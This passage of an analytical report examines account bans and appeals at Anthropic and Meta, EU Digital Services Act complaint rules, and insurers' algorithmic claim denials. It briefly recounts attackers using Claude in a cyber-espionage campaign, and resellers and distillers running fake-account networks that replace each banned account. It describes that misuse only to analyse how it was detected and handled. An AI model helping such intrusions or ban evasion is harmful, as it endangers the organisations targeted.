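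Roughly 90% of appeals failed, which ASI 启示录 (2026), in *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, took as a sign that appealing is almost pointless. It also assumed that most of the people appealing were heavy users and developers, but the figures don't show who appealed. Refusing 90% of appeals would be right if 90% of them came from people who had broken the rules.

Anthropic's figures are also hard to compare with those of other companies. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own systems. Those decisions include removing posts and making them less visible, so the 30% is not a benchmark for account bans.

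Anthropic could estimate its error rate by having experienced reviewers judge a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the original decisions. If 50 bans in a sample of 1,000 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The reviewers would need evidence about location and identity as well as the conversations, and they would make some errors themselves. The sample would still give a better measure of accuracy than the 398,000 appeals, because those come only from users who chose to complain.

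Such a sample would still miss the harmful accounts that Anthropic never banned. To estimate how many there are, the company would also have to sample open accounts, but serious misuse is so rare among them that a sample of 1,000 might not include a single case.

### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic does not break down bans by reason. A change in what it counts may explain part of the earlier rise, from 690,000 to 1.45 million. The two 2025 editions list only Usage Policy violations, while the January 2026 edition adds violations of the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. But the January and July 2026 editions list the same grounds, so this change does not explain the eightfold rise that followed.

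Child-safety enforcement accounts for far too few bans to explain it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual exploitation. Matches with known images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would be about 0.1% of the total.

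Fake accounts are a more plausible cause. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI laboratories of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. It says one of them, Moonshot AI, used 5,400 fake accounts between May and July (Inc. Russia, 2026). The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded. Those 5,400 accounts would be less than 0.05% of the half-year's bans, but resellers may run many more. According to AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, resellers keep networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. A reseller who opened 100 accounts a day could add 18,000 bans in six months without any new person using Claude.

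Anthropic has also tightened enforcement against people in countries where it does not offer Claude. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported in early July that the company was doing more to detect users in China who reached Claude through indirect channels. This effort may have begun before the half-year ended, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many bans it produced. Inc. Russia reported that several hundred Russian users lost access in May, a tiny part of the total.

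Appeals hardly changed as a share of bans, going from 3.6% to 3.5%. If nearly all the additional bans had hit automated accounts whose operators never appealed, that share should have fallen sharply. Either the mix of real and fake accounts stayed about the same, so many more real people lost their accounts than before, or the operators of fake accounts appealed too, so reviewers spent much of their time on appeals from people trying to deceive them.

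### The staff needed to read the appeals

To review an appeal properly, a reviewer has to find out what triggered the ban, look at the relevant activity and consider the user's explanation. Assuming this takes ten minutes per appeal, the 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer spends 900 hours on cases in half a year, that would require about 74 reviewers. The 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year would have required about ten.

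A company of Anthropic's size can afford 74 reviewers, but it may struggle to find and train them as quickly as appeals grow. If it had 60, only a fifth too few, and appeals arrived evenly, the team would decide 324,000 in six months and leave 74,000 waiting. A user who appealed on the last day would then wait about six weeks for a decision.

Reviewing every ban in the same way before it took effect would need about 2,100 people. Spending one minute per ban would reduce that to about 210, but would leave little time to check for anything except the most obvious mistakes. Anthropic could save time by grouping related accounts, since a reviewer who confirms that one operator controls 5,000 accounts can approve all the bans together. But if the accounts were wrongly linked, the reviewer could approve thousands of wrong bans at once.

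Anthropic may instead use Claude to sort the appeals or decide some of them. The company does not publish how it divides the work between people and software, how many reviewers it employs or how long they spend on a case. If the same model flagged an account and assessed the appeal, it could repeat any mistake, so users would need to know whether the second judgement was independent of the first.

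The half-yearly figures also don't include waiting times. The undated help page says replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more e-mail, and it gives no deadline. Anthropic's separate report under the EU's Digital Services Act (a law on how online services moderate content) covers complaint handling, but only for some features of Claude.ai and only from May to December 2025, before the jump in bans.

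### What banned users report

The best-documented complaint comes from Pato Molina, chief technology officer of Belo, a Latin American payments company. On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 of Belo's accounts, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina wrote on X that the company had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. More than 15 hours after his post, he said Anthropic had restored access. He also shared an e-mail in which the Safeguards team apologised for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal.

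The original notice said that automated systems had detected many signals of Usage Policy violations, which were then "reviewed by our team to validate our system's findings", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. If the notice is accurate, a person confirmed the suspension and Anthropic reversed it within about a day. The first reviewer may have had only the signals, while the second could read Belo's appeal and see that it was a real company. Or the first review may have been nominal. Molina called the suspension "a false positive", but Anthropic's e-mail, as Mint describes it, does not explain what went wrong.

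It is also unclear how long Belo would have waited without a viral post. Molina seemed to think the publicity had helped, joking that "Twitter is a service". If public attention does speed up appeals, customers with large followings can get decisions sooner than others. Even with the publicity, more than 60 people at Belo spent over 15 hours without a tool they relied on.

AppleInsider.ru published an unsuccessful appeal by a writer who had connected from a single Finnish network address and paid with his own Uzbek bank card. Anthropic supports both countries. It suspended him on the night of 1 October 2026 for "unusual activity", without saying what was unusual. He was told to expect an answer within ten days and received a final refusal in less than three. Outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal was right. A foreign network address does not prove where a user is, and Inc. Russia reported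 that some of the Russians banned that month had also used a single foreign address for over a year.

Other complaints from October concern nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the reason. If nationality was the reason, the help page does not warn users, because it refers to where someone creates an account, not to the passport they hold. A reviewer applying the location rule as written would have to ask where the subscriber lived.

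Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* found, based on users' posts and expert comments, that appeals over the October bans rarely succeeded. That fits the 11% overturn rate from earlier in the year, but it is weak evidence about whether the bans were correct. People whose accounts are restored quickly have little reason to post about it, and many of those refused may have broken the regional rules by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

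In several of these cases, users did not know what they had to disprove. Molina could say that Belo was a legitimate company, but he could not explain a particular conversation or payment because the notice did not identify one. Vague notices make it harder for innocent users to win appeals, so they may lower the overturn rate without making the bans more accurate. Anthropic has a reason to be vague, since a reseller who learns which signal led to a ban can avoid it next time. But it could still name the broad ground, such as location or cyberattacks, without revealing how it detected the violation. An honest user banned over location could then send proof of residence, while a reseller would learn very little.

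### Ten days to stop an espionage campaign

Appeals can correct bans imposed too readily, but when misuse is serious, the greater danger is banning an account too late. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers it believed were a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, according to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

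The response came too late to prevent break-ins in the small number of cases where the attackers succeeded. Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size, but an intruder can copy files within minutes. Anthropic stopped some activity early by banning accounts one by one during the investigation, but this risked alerting the attackers before it had found all their accounts.

Notifying the victims allowed them to change their passwords and look for what the attackers took. Bans alone were not enough, because closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who already has a stolen password.

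## Meta's account bans and the European right of appeal

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, closed 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, almost four times as many as Anthropic banned worldwide in its busiest half-year. Automated systems closed 92% of them, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Outsiders know more about Meta's appeals than about Anthropic's, partly because EU law gives users a right to complain and makes large platforms publish the results, and an outside board has examined one of Meta's bans in detail. In that case Meta was slow to notice threats against a journalist, while many other users complained that Meta had banned them for no reason they could find.

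### Two routes to a ban

Meta can close an account for many small violations or for one serious one, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board is a group of outside experts that Meta created to rule on difficult moderation decisions.

Small violations add up through strikes. When Meta removes a post, it may also put a strike on the account. A first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and Meta closes the account when strikes reach a set number. Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year. Meta doesn't give strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, but for severe violations the limit is four years.

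Meta can ban an account for a single serious violation. Its examples include child sexual exploitation, human exploitation, dealing in high-risk drugs, and threats that create a real risk of physical harm. Meta says it assesses each case individually, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board, which calls this route "one and done", found those factors so open-ended that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts.

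A mistake harms the user far more on this route, because someone whom Meta wrongly accuses of child exploitation loses the whole account at once, including its messages, contacts and photographs. With a mistaken strike, the user loses only a post and can object before anything worse happens. However, the strikes route is much too slow for a user who threatens to kill someone.

Instagram also has few penalties between a warning and a ban. Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods, but Meta told the Board that Instagram only stops them from broadcasting live. That feature is open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those never use it. A user with 300 followers would hardly notice the penalty before losing the account. The Board suggested temporarily blocking users from posting instead, since most violations are in posts.

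Users who look up the rules find contradictions. Meta states on one page that a 30-day block on creating content follows five strikes, and on another that it follows ten. The published list of restrictions applies only to Facebook, although Meta also counts strikes on Instagram.

### The threats against a journalist

In the Board's case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In another post he called her a "whore" and claimed, without evidence, that she had engaged in sexual activity with a public figure. She told the Board that he had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had incited his followers to threaten her on several platforms. She had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life.

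Meta did not review either bullseye picture promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated it to internal teams. Those teams removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike. Only after a second escalation did Meta identify the bullseye pictures as threats and close the account and the man's other accounts. Meta then referred its own decision to the Board.

On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the ban, in its first decision on the permanent closure of an account. It found that the pictures were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do the same. But it criticised the delay, which had exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period", and pointed out that a target without friends at Meta would have had no recourse.

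The published decision leaves out some details to protect her, so readers can't calculate how long the threats stayed up. It is also unclear why the first escalation failed to deal with them. The Board thought vague guidance for reviewers might be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that when users report an account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, so it could miss an older threat.

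Meta may also not have had enough context to judge the threats when the man posted the pictures. The Board has allowed violent language in other cases where it was a figure of speech, such as a protest slogan, and it relied partly on the journalist's own evidence to conclude that this man's threats were credible and imminent. The Board said Meta could have asked her for that evidence once she had complained. That seems right, and it is a good reason to give people who receive threats a direct way to reach reviewers. The Board proposed dedicated channels for journalists and other likely targets, and a programme through which platforms would share information about users who credibly threaten violence.

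OpenAI staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages months before the attack, and the company decided not to call the police. Meta made the right decision once a reviewer recognised the threats, but that happened only after two complaints from someone with inside contacts. Meta did not refer these threats to the police either, but its reason was that the journalist had reported them before its review.

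The Board also argued that the delay was unfair to the man who made the threats, because earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change. This is hard to accept, because Meta had already restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and had warned him after each violation. The argument is stronger for a user with no such record who loses an account over several old posts that Meta reviews together. The Board wanted Meta to be able to impose a long but temporary suspension for grave violations with mitigating circumstances.

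### Users who could not find out why

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who said they did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation when they had posted nothing like it. Others said they were banned because strangers had hacked their accounts. Some said Meta refused their appeals within moments. The comments show what happens to people who contest a ban, though not how common wrongful bans are.

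Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in New Zealand, lost his Meta account in May 2026. The notice said Meta did not allow people to exploit others for profit, and listed sex trafficking and forced labour among its examples. McDowall suspects the cause was a post from earlier that day looking for a paid babysitter, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026). If so, almost anyone reading the post would have seen the mistake. Without his account he could not pause his advertisements, and Meta had charged him NZ$1,319 for them by October. He estimated that he had also missed more than NZ$6,000 in bookings, which he would not get back even if Meta restored the account.

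Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach, spent nine months without her accounts before she learned that a picture of her toddler running around at the beach had triggered the ban. She did not object to Meta flagging the picture, but said the company could have told her to remove it. If Meta had briefly explained the problem in February, the matter might have been settled that day.

Hacked accounts are harder to review because the violation may be real even though the owner did nothing wrong. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). A reviewer who looked only at the material would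 have confirmed her ban, because seeing the mistake required knowing who had logged in and from where.

Some users pay to reach a person. McDowall bought a subscription that gave access to a human agent, raised his case five times and was then blocked. HK01's *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！記者實測4步救號 附3大禁忌＋避坑指南* explains that such agents can only pass a case to Meta's internal team and cannot restore an account themselves. Its reporter, who had up to seven Instagram accounts closed at once, put the success rate at about half, based on his own experience and what other users told him.

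Like the journalist, Rodney and Ross-Davie tried to contact Meta employees personally. Personal contacts helped the target of a threat, and press attention helped a banned user, so a person's chance of getting a proper review depended partly on who they knew. New Zealand's business ministry opened an inbox to help small businesses with suspended accounts. The ministry has forwarded Meta 457 matters from about 192 individuals and businesses, but it does not know how many got their accounts back.

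The Board's principles for fairer bans are that companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain an appeal in writing, and put human review first in borderline cases. The Board made no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, although some press reports mention them. It had separately asked Meta to assign appeals to someone other than the original reviewer. Meta replied that extending this to more kinds of case could bring "increased operational burden", according to Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*.

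### What Meta promised about people and AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", introducing each one after it had consistently outperformed current methods. The company would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. Meta reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A new AI support assistant would answer questions, explain why Meta had removed a post and help users follow their appeals.

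Press accounts differ over whether people would still decide appeals against bans. Meta wrote in its post that people will "continue to play a key role" in the riskiest and most critical decisions, and gave appeals of account disablement and reports to law enforcement as examples. The Next Web reported that Meta would let AI handle appeals against bans, but Meta did not say this in its post.

Meta did not specify what this key role would be. A person could read each appeal, read only the difficult ones that software passes on, or write the instructions and check a sample of results. Meta could therefore reject an appeal within minutes, without anyone reading it, and still keep its promise, so the post isn't proof that a person reviewed any particular appeal.

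Automated systems were already closing more than nine in ten of the Instagram accounts that Meta shut in the EU a year earlier, so the plan also changes less about bans than the headlines suggest. People still judged flagged posts, unusual cases and some appeals, and better AI could take over this work. The Next Web reported that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this kind of review.

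In July a Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He gave no method. The 13% figure could cover mistaken bans, wrongly removed posts or missed violations. The comparison depends on who decided what the right answer was. If the people and the AI system judged different cases, whichever had the easier cases would look better.

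Even if the 13% is accurate, more people could be wrongly banned. Suppose reviewers judge 1 million cases and get 50,000 wrong. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes would get 43,500 of them wrong. If the system is so cheap that Meta uses it on 3 million cases, it would get 130,500 wrong. It might also prevent much more harm, but the appeals process would have to handle more than twice as many mistakes.

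Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times asked about. Those cases are therefore not evidence against the new AI, but they do show that Meta's appeals failed to correct the mistakes. HK01 reported that Meta blamed mass bans in June 2026 on a technical error in its age checks and automated review, and said it had restored most of the accounts. Unlike a tired reviewer, who makes mistakes one at a time, a fault in shared software can affect thousands of people on the same day, and all of them then appeal together.

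### What the Digital Services Act gives users

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to appeal. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system, and Article 21 allows users to take a dispute to an independent body. Users can contest almost any moderation decision, from closing an account to hiding a comment. They can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported.

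Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints "in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" and to reverse a decision when the complaint shows that it was unjustified. They must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave them to software alone. European data-protection law also limits fully automated decisions, and those limits have mattered more for people whose work depends on an account.

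Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from Facebook and Instagram users in the first half of 2025. It took a median of 29 hours to act on reports of allegedly illegal content on Instagram, all of which Meta says are processed by people. The difference suggests that software settles many of the complaints, but it does not prove this, because the cases differ and a person may need only a minute for an easy complaint. Meta's complaint figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. The median also does not show how long the slowest cases take, such as Ross-Davie's, which took nine months.

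A fast appeal is of little use if the user can't add new information. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that the appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. This is not a ruling that Meta broke the law, but if the finding is correct, McDowall could not have told the reviewer about the babysitter, nor Rodney about the hackers. The Oversight Board made a similar point about automated appeals, that the same process with the same inputs will produce the same result.

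### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20(6) seems to require a person to review every complaint, but it can also be read more loosely. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), by Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, makes the case for the looser reading. They stress the word "supervision", which would allow staff to oversee the process without examining each complaint. They also rely on Recital 58, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, which says that complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". That wording applies human review to the system rather than to each complaint.

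The stricter reading relies on the word "decisions" in the other half of Article 20(6), which bars platforms from taking them solely by automated means. If software rejects a complaint and no person has any part in that case, the decision seems to rest on automated means alone, even if an expert checks a sample of the software's work the next month. A recital can help to interpret an article but does not override it. On the wording alone, the stricter reading seems at least as natural, and Griffin and Stallman concede that it looks that way at first sight.

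Their practical arguments are stronger. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and no workforce could carefully recheck even a small fraction of them. Moderators already work under quotas, often for poor pay, and adding to their workload would encourage them to approve the software's decisions. Verfassungsblog proposes that a smaller, better-paid group of experts study representative samples, find out why the software goes wrong and correct it.

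Sampling can reveal recurring errors that individual review might miss, but it directly corrects only the cases sampled. Suppose software rejects 100,000 complaints about bans, 5,000 of them wrongly. Experts who check 1,000 at random would find about 50 mistakes and could restore those accounts. They might also notice that many of the 50 involve family photographs at the beach, correct the fault and prevent thousands of future bans. Reviewers who handle one complaint at a time could easily miss such a pattern. But the other 4,950 people would remain banned unless the company also applied the correction to closed cases. Platforms would have to do this routinely for sampling to work as a remedy.

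Meta already supervises its systems in this sense. Before it launches a new automated tool, it records what the tool would have done and has people check the results. It also regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and human reviewers. If these checks satisfied Article 20(6), Meta could let software decide every complaint. Meta reports how often it reverses automated decisions, rather than what its audits find, as its indicator of accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how good the supervision is.

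The two sides agree more about bans than about anything else. Griffin and Stallman think people who lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. The Oversight Board also considers human review especially important for "one and done" violations.

The objection about the number of appeals is also weaker for bans. At the pace assumed earlier for Anthropic's appeals, the 11.9 million complaints about closed Instagram accounts in the EU would require about 2,200 reviewers. Most of those complaints concern "account integrity", a category that probably includes many of the fake and duplicate accounts that Griffin and Stallman would exempt. Without that category, about 620 reviewers would be enough. Meta says around 40,000 people work on safety and security.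 Finding 620 trained reviewers for one app in one region would be expensive, but not impossible for a company of that size.

### How many bans Meta reverses

Meta's figures for Instagram in the EU show in more detail which bans users contest. The table covers January to June 2025, before the AI plan, and its percentages are calculated from Meta's totals.

| Reason for closure | Accounts closed | Closed automatically | Complaints | Accounts restored | Share of complaints that succeeded |
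|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 37.2 million | 99% | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| Fraud and deception | 171,000 | 94% | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% |
| All other reasons | 6.4 million | 51% | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51% |
| Total | 43.7 million | 92% | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% |

Some complaints and restorations relate to bans from before January, so the columns do not all cover the same accounts. As with Anthropic's figures, a reversal does not always correct a mistake. In integrity cases, HK01's reporter got accounts back within minutes by proving his identity. Meta may count such a case as a restored account, although it resembles a bank unblocking a card after the customer answers a security question.

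The row for all other reasons is more troubling. It should include most of the bans for what people posted, and about half of the complaints in it succeeded. The number of accounts restored was roughly a quarter of the number Meta closed for those reasons. Only half of these closures were automatic, so people presumably had some part in the rest. This is a reason to doubt that involving a person in the decision is enough to make it accurate, although it does not prove that people made as many mistakes as the software, because Meta does not show which bans it reversed.

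Meta's own indicator, the share of all automated actions that it reversed, was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in the same period. This is far lower than the 39% in the table, but the two figures are compatible because Meta's includes decisions that nobody contested. It also mixes bans with decisions about single posts.

Meta reversed 6.1% of its automated removals of Instagram posts in Spanish, but 16.3% in Slovak and 22.1% in Danish. Platforms also left up Slovak posts that broke the rules. When the Slovak association digiQ contested posts that had stayed up, mostly hate speech in Slovak, an outside dispute body found violations in 84% of the cases where it could see the post. digiQ chose which posts to contest, so 84% is not the error rate for Slovak posts in general. Still, software that works poorly in a language may both remove harmless posts and leave hateful ones up, and a stricter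 or looser threshold would not solve that. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. If they work well, the gap between the Danish and Spanish reversal rates should shrink in future reports.

Across all platforms in the EU, users contested 165 million decisions and succeeded 30% of the time, resulting in nearly 50 million reversals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) credits these reversals to the Act. Many people got a post or an account back, but some platforms already accepted appeals before the Act, and the Commission does not estimate how many of the reversals would have happened without it.

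### Taking a ban to an outside body

A user who loses the internal appeal can go to a dispute body under Article 21. National regulators have certified nine such bodies in eight EU countries. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the service is normally free for users, because the platforms pay, and that the bodies should decide within 90 days. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling.

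Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, received more than 24,000 disputes in a year, found 12,400 of them eligible and decided about 10,300, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, published in May 2026. The Centre asks the platform for the post in question or, after a ban, for the last post that led to the ban. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the case.

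The Centre decided 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, by default in the user's favour. It saw the content in only about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Including the default decisions raises users' success rate to 88%, but most of those wins don't show whether the platform was right.

Almost three quarters of the cases behind the 59% are about posts that platforms had left up, not bans, and campaign groups that look for clear violations contested many of those posts. For bans alone, the Centre overturned 35% of decisions, and it had the content to judge fewer than 150 of them. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspended accounts, which users most wanted the Centre to review, so it could properly review at most 3% of those disputes.

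Most of this gap comes from Meta. Users brought more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100, or about 2%. The Centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide it. In some cases platforms say they cannot find the post, even when the user has provided all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary.

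Most of the suspended users had supposedly violated rules about accounts, so for some bans there may be no offending post to send. If Meta closed an account because it seemed fake, for example, it must still have had some evidence, such as login records or links to other accounts. If it can't share this evidence with a certified body, nobody outside the company can check the largest category of bans. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are now discussing standards for what platforms should send.

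Many people with the worst complaints can't use the Centre. It does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, and Rodney's case involved both. The Hungarian body also rejected cases in which Meta or another platform suspended an account after a hack, saying there was no separate decision to challenge.

With so many percentages in circulation, it helps to see what each one is a share of.

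| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 30% reversed | 165 million decisions that users contested with the platforms themselves (European Commission) |
| 39% restored | 11.9 million complaints about closed Instagram accounts in the EU in half a year (Meta) |
| 4.1% reversed | All automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in that half-year, contested or not (Meta) |
| 52% overturned | Closed cases among 1,800 disputes at outside bodies about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 (European Commission) |
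| 59% overturned | About 2,900 disputes of all kinds in which the body saw the content (Appeals Centre Europe) |
| 35% overturned | Fewer than 150 disputes about bans in which the body saw the content (Appeals Centre Europe) |

### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Winning an appeal restores an account only if the platform acts on the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe gets no consistent information about whether platforms do. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, asks them systematically, and Eder and colleagues report its results for 2025. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the differences between platforms are too large for this interest to explain.

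User Rights measures success in two ways. The first is the share of cases that ended as it had recommended, including those where it agreed with the platform and nothing needed to change. This was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. The second is the share of cases in which the complainant got what they wanted, either through a ruling or because the platform gave way early. This was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta.

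Missing content probably explains part of Meta's result. Across the platforms, User Rights decided 66% of its disputes about restricted content without the information it needed for a full review, nearly always in the complainant's favour. A company that sends nothing will lose most of its cases by default. It may then see little reason to follow a ruling made without the evidence, even though the evidence was missing because the company didn't send it.

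TikTok's record suggests that the system can work when the platform takes part. In March 2025 a Romanian user contested a suspension for hate speech. TikTok sent the Appeals Centre the post in May, and the Centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike. The user still waited at least about two months. The Centre takes 65 days on average, in addition to the time for the internal appeal, and a business that depends on its account loses customers during that time.

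The same weakness affects people who want a platform to remove something. In March 2026, after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the non-profit Vigilia Tech contested hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of them and found that Meta should have removed every one, but several were still online.

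## Health insurers' denials: sign-off in bulk and reversal after the fact

In the United States, health insurers use software to help choose which claims to refuse, and patients can appeal, much as banned users can. Many states require a doctor working for the insurer to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Patients have sued over two systems, Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, arguing that software made the decisions and the doctors' review was nominal or missing. PxDx checks bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, so a wrong refusal can leave the patient without that care.

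### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. When a claim comes in for a listed test or treatment, software compares it with the patient's diagnosis. The software approves the claim automatically if the two match and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

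ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Doctors would need 100 hours to sign off 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. They would need 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, the time assumed earlier for an appeal against an account ban. That would occupy about 167 doctors full-time for the two months. Three medical directors handled about 264,000 PxDx cases in January and February 2022. They could not have considered the patients individually at that speed, even if every denial was correct under Cigna's policy.

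The system saved money partly by making it cheap to refuse small claims. A conventional denial involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, for example, it was paying for a nerve test without checking any files. It added the test to the PxDx list after its staff estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

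Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It describes PxDx as a simple way to sort claims for common, low-cost procedures and speed up payment. When patients sued in California, Cigna said it uses technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reported. It also says the review takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care.

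The last point is a real difference from nH Predict. The argument about coding is weaker, because Cigna gave patients medical reasons for its denials. It refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The denial letter said the test was not "medically necessary" and carried a medical director's signature. If PxDx only compared codes, no doctor had judged whether the test was medically necessary.

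Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. His doctor had found the deficiency through that test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients pursue a $350 claim that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

### How nH Predict works

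Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers. These insurers receive a fixed monthly payment per member, however much care the member uses, so they have a financial reason to refuse care. The disputes over nH Predict concern post-acute care, such as several weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay.

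NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed the algorithm. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million patients to estimate their length of stay and discharge date, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and their families filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota.

Such an estimate can be accurate on average and still be a bad reason to stop paying. Suppose patients with a certain fracture need 20 days on average, but some need 10 and others 40. A nursing home can use the 20-day estimate to plan its beds, but if the insurer stopped paying on day 20, the slower patients would go home halfway through their recovery.

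The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in this way. Drawing on an investigation by the health news site STAT, they say the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of their projected length, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the projections. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would have left staff almost no room for judgement, though a target for the average stay would have left more.

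UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict for coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The company describes the tool as a guide that informs providers, families and caregivers about the care a patient may need, according to JD Supra.

The dispute therefore depends on whether staff could depart from the estimate. An employee who sees an estimate of 20 days and can approve 35 is using it as a guide. If a manager would punish her for approving 35, the estimate effectively determines the outcome, as it did for the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes. Even staff who are free to disagree may accept the estimate out of automation bias.

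### How few denials appeals correct

The lawsuit is best known for two figures, a "90% error rate" and a 0.2% appeal rate. The first is actually an overturn rate, and the plaintiffs allege it only "upon information and belief", as the Tumbler Ridge families do with their claim about Lehane.

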